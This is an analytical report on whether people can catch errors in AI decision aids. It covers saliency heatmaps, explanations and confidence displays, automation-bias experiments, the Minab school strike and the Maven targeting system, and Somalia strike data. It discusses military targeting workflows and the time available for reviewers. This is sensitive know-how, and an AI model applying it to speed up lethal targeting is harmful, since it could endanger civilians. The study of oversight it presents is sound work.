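A heatmap shows which regions of an image influenced a classifier's score, and it can do this accurately even when the label is wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a network that detected a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of sheep. Their heatmap for the "cow" score highlighted a black sheep, which the network had possibly misclassified because its training data contained few black sheep. A person still had to recognise the animal as a sheep to know that the label was wrong.

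A correct label can also have an odd-looking heatmap. A network may correctly label a car because of the road beneath it, and an accurate heatmap would then highlight the road. An officer who rejected every label with an odd-looking heatmap would therefore reject some correct ones. Trusting every sensible-looking heatmap would have meant accepting "patrol boat", since the bow is a sensible place to look for a weapon.

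Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether sensible-looking heatmaps go with correct labels on chest X-rays. They trained two classifiers at one hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at that hospital and others. For every decision, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding had a heatmap more concentrated on the chest than a randomly chosen false one.

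At the original hospital, this probability was 48% for one classifier and 52% for the other, which is about chance. The score's distance above the classifier's threshold was a better guide, at 65% and 66%. Adding the heatmap measure to a detector based on the scores never improved it by more than about one percentage point. In Vietnam, one classifier's heatmaps carried some information, but the relation was the reverse of the one at the original hospital, so a detector tuned at the original hospital got worse. The study had no human readers, and a radiologist might notice things in a heatmap that a single number doesn't capture. The study is still strong evidence against treating a well-placed heatmap as confirmation.

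Heatmaps are more useful for judging a classifier as a whole than for judging one label on one ship, which is the officer's task at sea. In the *Grad-CAM* experiments, they helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. Engineers could use them before deployment, for instance to catch a network like Shaya's that recognises military vehicles by the ground around them.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

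An explanation can improve average accuracy without helping people catch errors. If the software is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy but also let more of its mistakes through. Studies therefore need to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they correct wrong advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw written reasons, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both. Participants who saw everything were more accurate than those who saw only the overall verdict (67% compared with 62%), but they overrode a smaller share of the AI's wrong verdicts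 (35% compared with 44%).

The opposite result came from one of three experiments by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Written explanations from a language model made people better at both tasks:

| Task and what the display added | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected |
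|---|---|---|
| Car prices: separate verdicts | 70% → 75% | 42% → 36% |
| Car prices: written reasons | 70% → 75% | 40% → 38% |
| Logic questions: written reasons | 63% → 89% | 28% → 48% |
| Logic questions: probabilities | 63% → 55% | 28% → 35% |

For car prices, people made slightly fewer corrections with written reasons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even in the best case, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

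The difference is probably because a reader can check a logical argument line by line against the question, whereas a statement about how an AI valued a car does not prove what the car is worth. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

Explanations look less promising for visual tasks. Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people abstract picture puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when the AI's answer appeared, then stayed at about 49% when a heatmap or written explanation followed, although confidence rose. In a second experiment with 100 people, those shown written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors and those shown probabilities corrected 38%, but the differences between display types were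 not statistically significant.

Heatmaps also gave radiographers little help. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 qualified and student radiographers. The participants judged each image unaided, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the software's diagnosis and percentage confidence. The software was right on 12 of 21 examinations, and in one case it gave a wrong diagnosis with a confidence of 99.3%.

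| | Accuracy unaided | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 49% | 49% | 63% |
| Software wrong | 62% | 59% | 58% |

When the patient had an injury, accuracy fell significantly after people saw the heatmap, then rose again after they saw the diagnosis. Each person saw only three examinations, and many used a mobile phone, so the exact numbers are weak evidence. But the results show no sign that the heatmap helped people notice the software's errors.

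Written reasons can mislead more than highlighting does. In a study of tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasons significantly increased people's reliance on wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. The camp display of HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB uses bar charts to show which features drove a threat assessment. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion most often when shown bar charts (59% of the time), and people without it did so most often when shown text (73%).

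An explanation also draws attention away from the thing it explains. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that nurse schedulers who received explanations of AI advice spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They liked the explanations but accepted about as much advice as before. A heatmap laid over a ship also covers part of the ship, so an officer should be able to remove the heatmap with one click.

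### Does displayed uncertainty help?

An officer can use a confidence score to judge when to doubt a classification, but not to work out the right one. The evidence closest to military work comes from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment designed in consultation with the Australian defence organisation. Participants chose between two plans for using uninhabited vehicles, with advice that was right 75% of the time. They chose better when shown how the software had reached its recommendation, but not when shown its confidence. The explanation covered factors that participants were also weighing, such as the vehicles' capabilities and the conditions, so they could check the software's reasoning.

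Another problem is that people and software often find the same cases hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice. This did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the low-confidence cases too. If a ship is half hidden in fog, the officer may be as unable to identify it as the classifier, and a low-confidence warning is useful mainly as a reason to wait or move closer.

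The submarine display shows the two leading labels side by side. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a similar idea by showing people an AI's top two answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the AI's first answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant.

Neither label was right for the whaling ship, so the display should also offer "neither" or "unknown". Officers may be reluctant to choose these options. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), mere access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. One remedy would be to make "unknown" the default until the officer enters a reason to change it.

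### Raw pictures and second sources

An officer can't check a label on a screen that shows only labels, so the original picture has to be available. But people who can see the picture may still follow the label. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

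Experience protected readers better in a smaller study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers saw scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. If the same is true at sea, a navy that wants its officers to overrule a classifier has to keep training them to recognise ships without its help.

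New information, such as the close-ups that revealed the children near the camp, helps the operator more than another look at the old picture. A radio call to the vessel or a scout's report can help even more, because it doesn't depend on the camera.

A second source can agree with the first without confirming the classification. The submarine's sonar and camera agreed only about the number of ships, which was no evidence of whether any was hostile. Agreement between two verdicts from one system can be even more misleading. In the car-price experiment, the same AI model produced the photograph and specification verdicts, and Mishra and colleagues selected the cars so that the overall verdict was no more likely to be right when the two agreed. Showing people that the verdicts agreed still cut their overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. Showing them a disagreement made no difference.

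A person who judges the case without seeing the AI's answer gives a more independent judgement. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this arrangement in *Beyond AI advice*, using more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. If the person and the AI agreed, their answer stood. If they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. This was 4.5 points more accurate than giving people AI advice.

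The AI was right 77% of the time, and the gain came from accepting more of its correct answers. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who had made up their own minds before seeing the advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time. The arrangement would therefore be a bad choice where a wrong answer can sink a fishing boat. A navy could keep the independent judgements but respond to a disagreement by holding fire and gathering more information. It would then miss more real threats or respond to them late, as the earlier cost formula implies.

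### Judging first

Asking officers to record their own judgement before they see the label is a form of cognitive forcing, a design approach that interrupts automatic acceptance. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, though it mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that cognitive forcing also made people rely less on correct advice.

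Forcing doesn't reliably reduce the influence of wrong AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study also gave their own answer first, and their accuracy still dropped by about five points when the software was wrong.

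Having the operator judge before seeing the software's answer takes time and delays that answer. The officer could easily spend 20 seconds on an unaided look at the fishing boat, which would not come under fire for 15 minutes. But there were only five seconds to spare with the friendly jet, and withholding a missile warning to get an unbiased opinion could get the crew killed if the missile were real. A compromise for fast threats would be to show at once that something is approaching, with its speed and course, and add the software's label a moment later.

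### What a logged click proves

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB say the camp system logs the officer's confirming clicks and its own reports "to ensure that informed decisions were taken". A log can't ensure this, because it proves only that somebody clicked while a notice was on the screen, not that they read and understood it. An image blinks red until the officer clicks on it, so a busy officer has a good reason to click just to stop the blinking.

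Operators are less likely to skip an AI's explanation if they have to answer a question about it. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to select the features that the explanation had highlighted before they could continue. This showed that they had read the explanation, but they could pass without examining the case itself. A naval version could ask the officer to mark the object that raised the "patrol boat" score and name it. To answer "harpoon", the officer would have to look at the ship.

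The record should also show how a judgement changed. A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and looking for changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) adds the time the advice appeared, because without it a reviewer can't tell whether a person copied the AI's mistake or made the same one independently.

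Suppose an officer and the software both called a whaling ship a patrol boat. If the officer entered "patrol boat" before the software's label appeared, both misread the picture, and a better camera or more training in ship recognition might help. If the officer first entered "unknown" and switched two seconds after the label appeared, the officer probably copied the software. A log of clicks would not distinguish the two cases, because in both it would show that the officer acknowledged the warning and confirmed the label.

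The reasons for a decision are also worth recording. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, asked participants after each decision whether they had relied on the AI's verdict, its certainty, its explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge. People don't always know what influenced them, and an officer who expects an inquiry may give the answer that looks best. Software can partly check these answers by recording whether the officer opened the original picture, which part they enlarged and for how long. This is the only part of such a record that would be practical when a jet is 40 seconds away, because it doesn't require asking the officer anything.

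## Errors in the data that raise no warning: the Minab school strike

An officer who opens the original picture can catch a classifier's mistake, but only if the picture is recent. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US target records still listed the building as part of a military facility. A warning about low confidence could not have prevented this, because the mistake was in a record that the software and its users treated as fact.

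Records like this can become wrong as they age. Suppose analysts are 99% sure that a site is military when they add it to a database, and that 1% of military sites turn civilian each year. After seven years, the probability that the site is still military is $0.99 \times 0.99^7$, or about 92%, so about 77 of every 1,000 such entries are wrong. After ten years, it is just under 90%, the threshold for attack in the earlier ship example. The entry is still labeled "military", and software that ignores its age will show the same confidence as on the first day. These rates are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones without knowing when someone last checked each site.

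### The Maven Smart System

Palantir, a US software company, makes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's 2017 Maven project. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The software combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). It also cross-references military databases with public information, according to Defense One (2026).

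Users can ask Maven for a list of targets of one kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. Maven also recommends which unit should attack, with which munitions and by which route. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Language models summarise documents for it. Anthropic's Claude did this from late 2024, but the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon has since barred it and turned to OpenAI and others.

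People select all the targets, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual steps for a fixed site chosen in advance. Analysts add the site to a list kept by US Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, and military lawyers scrutinise the list. Reviewers look at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they notice something odd, they can have image-recognition software compare old and new satellite pictures. A commander then decides whether to attack.

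This keeps a human in the loop, and more than one person can say no. But target vetting, which matters greatly here, is optional. It tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times.

Maven's published accuracy figures measure object recognition. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The data are old for a system of this kind, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't measure how often Maven reports a target where there is none. The figures also have little bearing on Minab, where even a perfect classifier would not have helped without a recent picture of the building.

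### A school in a military database

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut it off from the base next door. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Erfan (2026) relays these details from Bloomberg's investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

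An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. According to The Decoder, its automated replacement is years late, and the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Outdated data was not a new problem, as some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

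Centcom officers then reportedly produced coordinates for the strike from the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated entry without checking it against current imagery (Just Security). They could have found the mistake in public sources, because the school had a website and had been online for years, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Business Standard (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

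At least two missiles hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy, though in July an AP reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number of munitions as unknown. A teacher who survived said the missiles struck less than a minute apart. Accounts of when the strike happened range from 10:45 to about 11:20 a.m.

The number of deaths is also uncertain, though less so than it was. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. By then, the local Iranian prosecutor had reduced an earlier count of 168 to 156, including a fetus. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged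 13 or under. This minimum is the best-supported figure because Airwars looked for independent sources instead of accepting the prosecutor's list.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Erfan reports that the UN considers the strike likely to meet the legal definition of a war crime.

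### How much did AI contribute?

In March, officials and former officers mostly blamed people. Klare cites a New York Times report in which officials attributed the mistake to "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources agreed, explaining that AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound in Minab was a known, fixed site that had probably come from a list the US had compiled over decades.

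Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. But that applies only to software set up to run such checks. Maven, which the US used throughout the campaign, did not flag the school.

Bloomberg's September report, citing officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review, gave AI a larger role. Erfan's headline mentions only AI, but the article lists several causes: outdated intelligence and imagery, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes rather than hours. Some Centcom personnel reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab.

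Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If users' expectations were as reported, they were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its job. This failure is more specific than "overreliance", and a force can fix it by listing which checks the software performs and which people must do.

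According to a moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations, Cooper has said that humans make the final decisions on the use of force. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report, because a person can make the final decision without checking the evidence. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that former officials believed the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

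Accounts conflict on how the school became a target. Albergotti's sources point to the old list. Klare writes that, according to Centcom's preliminary assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though he calls AI's role unclear. If the site came from the old list, AI contributed mainly by speeding up the campaign, but if Maven proposed it, the software may also have made a seven-year-old error look like a new finding.

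Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight than the March accounts because its sources took part in an investigation whose members had months to examine the evidence. But those sources were anonymous, and the review itself could settle the question. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say an officer from outside Centcom submitted a first version of the review in April and Centcom has held it since.

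### Minutes per target

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. By the White House's count, it struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The time available to check each target depends on the size of the staff:

$$\text{minutes per target} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{minutes each of them works}}{\text{targets} \times \text{checks per target}}$$

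The number of people who reviewed the targets is not public. With an invented staff of 20, each working a 12-hour shift, the results are:

| Targets in a day | One person checks each | Two people check each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 340 | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |

Requiring a second signature halves the time available for each check unless the force also adds staff. Two hurried people who read the same outdated entry will probably both approve it.

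Cutting staff reduces the time available to review each target, just as adding targets does. Erfan reports that the Pentagon reduced its civilian-protection staff by about 90% and the team at Centcom from ten people to one. If that team had reviewed all 1,000 targets in one shift, ten people would have had about seven minutes for each target and one person would have had 43 seconds. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. In July, The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's civilian-protection center. The center had lost most of its employees and abandoned a database of records, and it was building an AI assistant to speed up its work.

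These calculations overstate the time pressure if reviewers began earlier. A fixed building can stay on a target list for years, and spreading the review over two days instead of one doubles the time per target. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack.

If a reviewer needed half an hour to find a recent satellite image, compare it with the old one and search for the site online, 42 people could have checked 1,000 targets in one 12-hour shift. More than 100,000 people use Maven, though few of them are likely to be trained for this work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that even in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. Still, a shortage of 42 reviewers would reflect the military's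 priorities rather than a limit of human judgement.

The force could also sort the list by date, which requires no AI, and check the oldest entries first. If 200 of the 1,000 targets had no image from the past five years, the hypothetical staff of 20 would have 72 minutes for each of those.

### Who could have stopped the strike

Several people could have kept the school off the list or stopped the attack, but each would have needed something different.

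| Moment | Who could act | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The analyst who noticed the changes | A way to put the note into the target database |
| Later reviews | Analysts responsible for the entry | The note or a recent image |
| Target vetting, if it took place | Analysts testing the intelligence | A recent image and time to compare it |
| The last two days | Reviewers | Old and new images side by side, or a web search |
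| Approval | The commander | The age of the evidence and the result of any vetting |
| After launch | Whoever controlled the missiles | News of the school before impact |

The analyst apparently had no power over the target list. The commander could already refuse any target but, as far as is known, did not know what the analyst knew, so an override button on the commander's screen would not have helped.

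After launch, operators could have aborted the strike only if the missiles accepted new commands and someone learned of the school during the flight. The two hits were less than a minute apart, so nobody could realistically have stopped the second missile in response to the first explosion.

If the commander had seen "newest image: seven years old" beside the target and refused approval until somebody obtained a newer one, that would have protected the school even if the commander didn't know it was a school. Under the cost formula, waiting does little harm when a building will still be there the next day, though people and equipment inside it may be gone. A rule requiring a recent image before any fixed target goes forward would also have protected the school, without requiring anyone to suspect a mistake.

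A strike a few hours later might have hit an almost empty building. Teachers had told families that the school was closing because of the war, and many parents say the missiles came half an hour or less after the first notice. Nobody making the decision had a reason to wait for the school to empty, but a pause for a new image would have had the same effect.

It remains unclear whether anyone at Centcom ordered the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Shanahan said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. If the vetting did take place, making it compulsory would not be enough, because the people doing it must have missed the school or relied on the same old images.

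### Changes at Central Command

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

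These changes address the right problem. Some targeting experts also favour automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, which might well have identified a school with its own website. Such checks will be weaker for schools with no online presence, and an enemy could create false listings to protect its bases.

People will also have to check the new flags. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets are civilian, and the software flags 4 of them along with 10% of the others. Checking the roughly 104 flagged targets at half an hour each would take 52 hours, about a tenth of the time needed to check every target. That is a gain, provided that reviewers don't start dismissing flags because about 25 out of 26 are false alarms.

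The fifth civilian site has no flag. A careful reviewer who might have wondered before the change whether anyone had checked the site may now assume that Maven did. Some Centcom staff reportedly made that assumption about Minab even before the software had such a function. The display should therefore distinguish "checked against an image from last week" from "no recent image available", instead of showing no flag in both cases.

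Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a commander may reject a site today and find it on another list next month unless somebody changes the entry. A rejection should therefore also prompt someone to correct the record, which the analyst's note in 2019 did not do.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether AI-assisted targeting makes war more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for a wider pattern in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Airwars and The Intercept published the study together in November 2026. It compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures:

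| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If the number killed per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

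The change in the share of harmful strikes could easily be due to chance because the numbers are so small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31.

The study also can't separate Maven's effect from other changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The US loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths without AI. If there were a similar country where the rules changed but Maven was absent, a comparison with it would have been more informative.

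Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that AI increased the harm. They are consistent with the possibility that finding targets faster leads to more strikes and therefore more deaths, even if each strike is no less careful than before.

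Individual cases show more directly how AI can contribute to a death. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed their friend Barakat. Barakat later said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, so any mistake was in the judgement that the people inside were a threat.

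Researchers could test Maven's effect properly if they knew which strikes had used it. In March 2026, a US military spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had involved AI. Both had asked about the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by strikes in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official had said at the time that those strikes used AI targeting. If the military cannot tell which strikes involved AI, it cannot compare their error rates with those of other strikes or find out how often commanders rejected Maven's recommendations.

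## Whether people override the right recommendations

The US military says it cannot tell which of its strikes involved AI, so evidence on how well people override AI recommendations has to come from experiments and investigations of individual incidents.

People can make two opposite errors when a machine advises them. Automation bias means following the advice when it is wrong, or missing what the machine fails to flag, which leaves the machine's mistakes in place. Algorithm aversion means rejecting the advice when it is right, which adds new mistakes.

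### When overriding lowers the error rate

Suppose a system sorts objects into two classes, hostile and harmless, and gets a share e of them wrong. Operators override a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. With only two classes, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, and overriding a right answer always produces a mistake. The final error rate is therefore

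$$E = e(1-h) + (1-e)f$$

The first term is the machine's errors that operators let through, and the second is the errors they introduce. Overriding helps only if E is smaller than e, which means

$$eh > (1-e)f, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

Take a system that is wrong 10% of the time and operators who catch 60% of its mistakes. In 1,000 cases the result depends on how often they also reject right answers:

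| | They reject 5% of right answers | They reject 10% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 40 | 40 |
| New errors | 45 | 90 |
| Total errors with overrides | 85 | 130 |
| Total errors without overrides | 100 | 100 |

The break-even point is an f of about 6.7%, where f is the share of the machine's correct recommendations that the operator rejects. An operator who rejects 10% of them adds more errors than they prevent, even if they catch most of the machine's mistakes.

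A more accurate machine makes the test harder to pass, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to spoil.

| Machine's error rate | How many times likelier operators must be to reject a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

Operators also tend to catch a smaller share of the mistakes when the machine is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So as the machine becomes more reliable, h is likely to fall while the required ratio rises.

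An operator who rarely overrides the system can make fewer errors than one who often does. Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time. One operator reviews the same information, catches 60% of the mistakes and rejects 5% of the right answers, which raises the error rate from 5% to 6.75%. A second operator overrides only after receiving information the system lacks, such as a patrol's radio report. This operator catches 10% of the mistakes and rejects 0.2% of the right answers, which lowers the error rate to 4.7%.

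### Operators who may only withhold force

The calculation so far treats all mistakes as equally bad and lets operators change either answer. A force could instead allow them only to withhold force, so that they can turn "attack" into "hold fire" but never the reverse. Let q be the share of attack recommendations that are wrong, and let h and f now be the shares of wrong and right attacks that operators cancel. With $C_a$ as the cost of attacking a civilian and $C_m$ as the cost of missing a threat, overriding helps when

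$$q\,h\,C_a > (1-q)\,f\,C_m$$

If 10% of the recommended attacks are wrong and attacking a civilian is nine times as bad as missing a threat, the required ratio of h to f drops from 9 to 1. Operators then do more good than harm as long as they cancel a larger share of the wrong attacks than of the right ones.

If an attack on civilians counts as 9 units of harm and a missed threat as 1, the operators who made matters worse in the first table now halve the total harm. Of 1,000 recommended attacks, 100 would hit civilians, causing 900 units of harm. The operators cancel 60% of the wrong attacks and 10% of the right ones, which leaves 40 attacks on civilians (360 units) and 90 missed threats (90 units). This raises the number of mistakes from 100 to 130 but reduces the total harm to 450 units.

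The case is even stronger when most alarms are false. The detector in the earlier example raised 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. If the system recommended an attack after every alarm, the same operators would save 297 harmless vessels and let 9 hostile ones go.

Overriding a recommendation to hold fire requires far better judgment than overriding a recommendation to attack. Suppose 1% of the objects that the system would spare are hostile. If the two kinds of error are weighted as before, an operator would have to be 891 times as likely to order an attack on a hostile object as on a harmless one for these overrides to be justified. This ratio, h/f, measures the strength of an override as evidence of hostility, so it matches the strength of evidence needed to raise a 1% chance of hostility to the 90% threshold for firing. The size of the ratio supports requiring a second person's agreement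 before an operator attacks against the system's recommendation.

Operators who may only withhold force can do nothing about an attacker the system has labelled harmless. They can also do harm if wrongly holding fire is worse than wrongly firing. If planners count missing a suicide boat as four times as bad as sinking a civilian one, the required ratio rises from 9 to 36.

### The aircraft identification experiment

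Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as wing and tail shape.

Participants first practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they had ten or seven seconds and saw only part of each aircraft. After giving a first answer, they usually saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They could then keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

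People changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it would have matched the first answer about half the time, leaving little reason to change it. When the advice differed from their first answer, people probably switched to the advised answer in nearly half the cases.

Horowitz and Kahn measured experience with AI using an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and use. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% for people with some background, and fell to 16% at the top. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

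But the rate of switching measures how open people are to advice, and some participants had good reason to be open. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. Somebody who is guessing should accept advice from a well-tested system. The "extensively tested" AI was actually no more accurate than the other one, but participants had no way of knowing that.

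Skill made people more independent of the AI. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. The skilled participants also paid more attention to how the AI was described, changing their answers about 20% of the time when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was not. But after advice from a well-tested human analyst, they changed their answers about 24% of the time, as often as everyone else.

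### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who would do this job. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested that claim by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 original survey respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main comparison included only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

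| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

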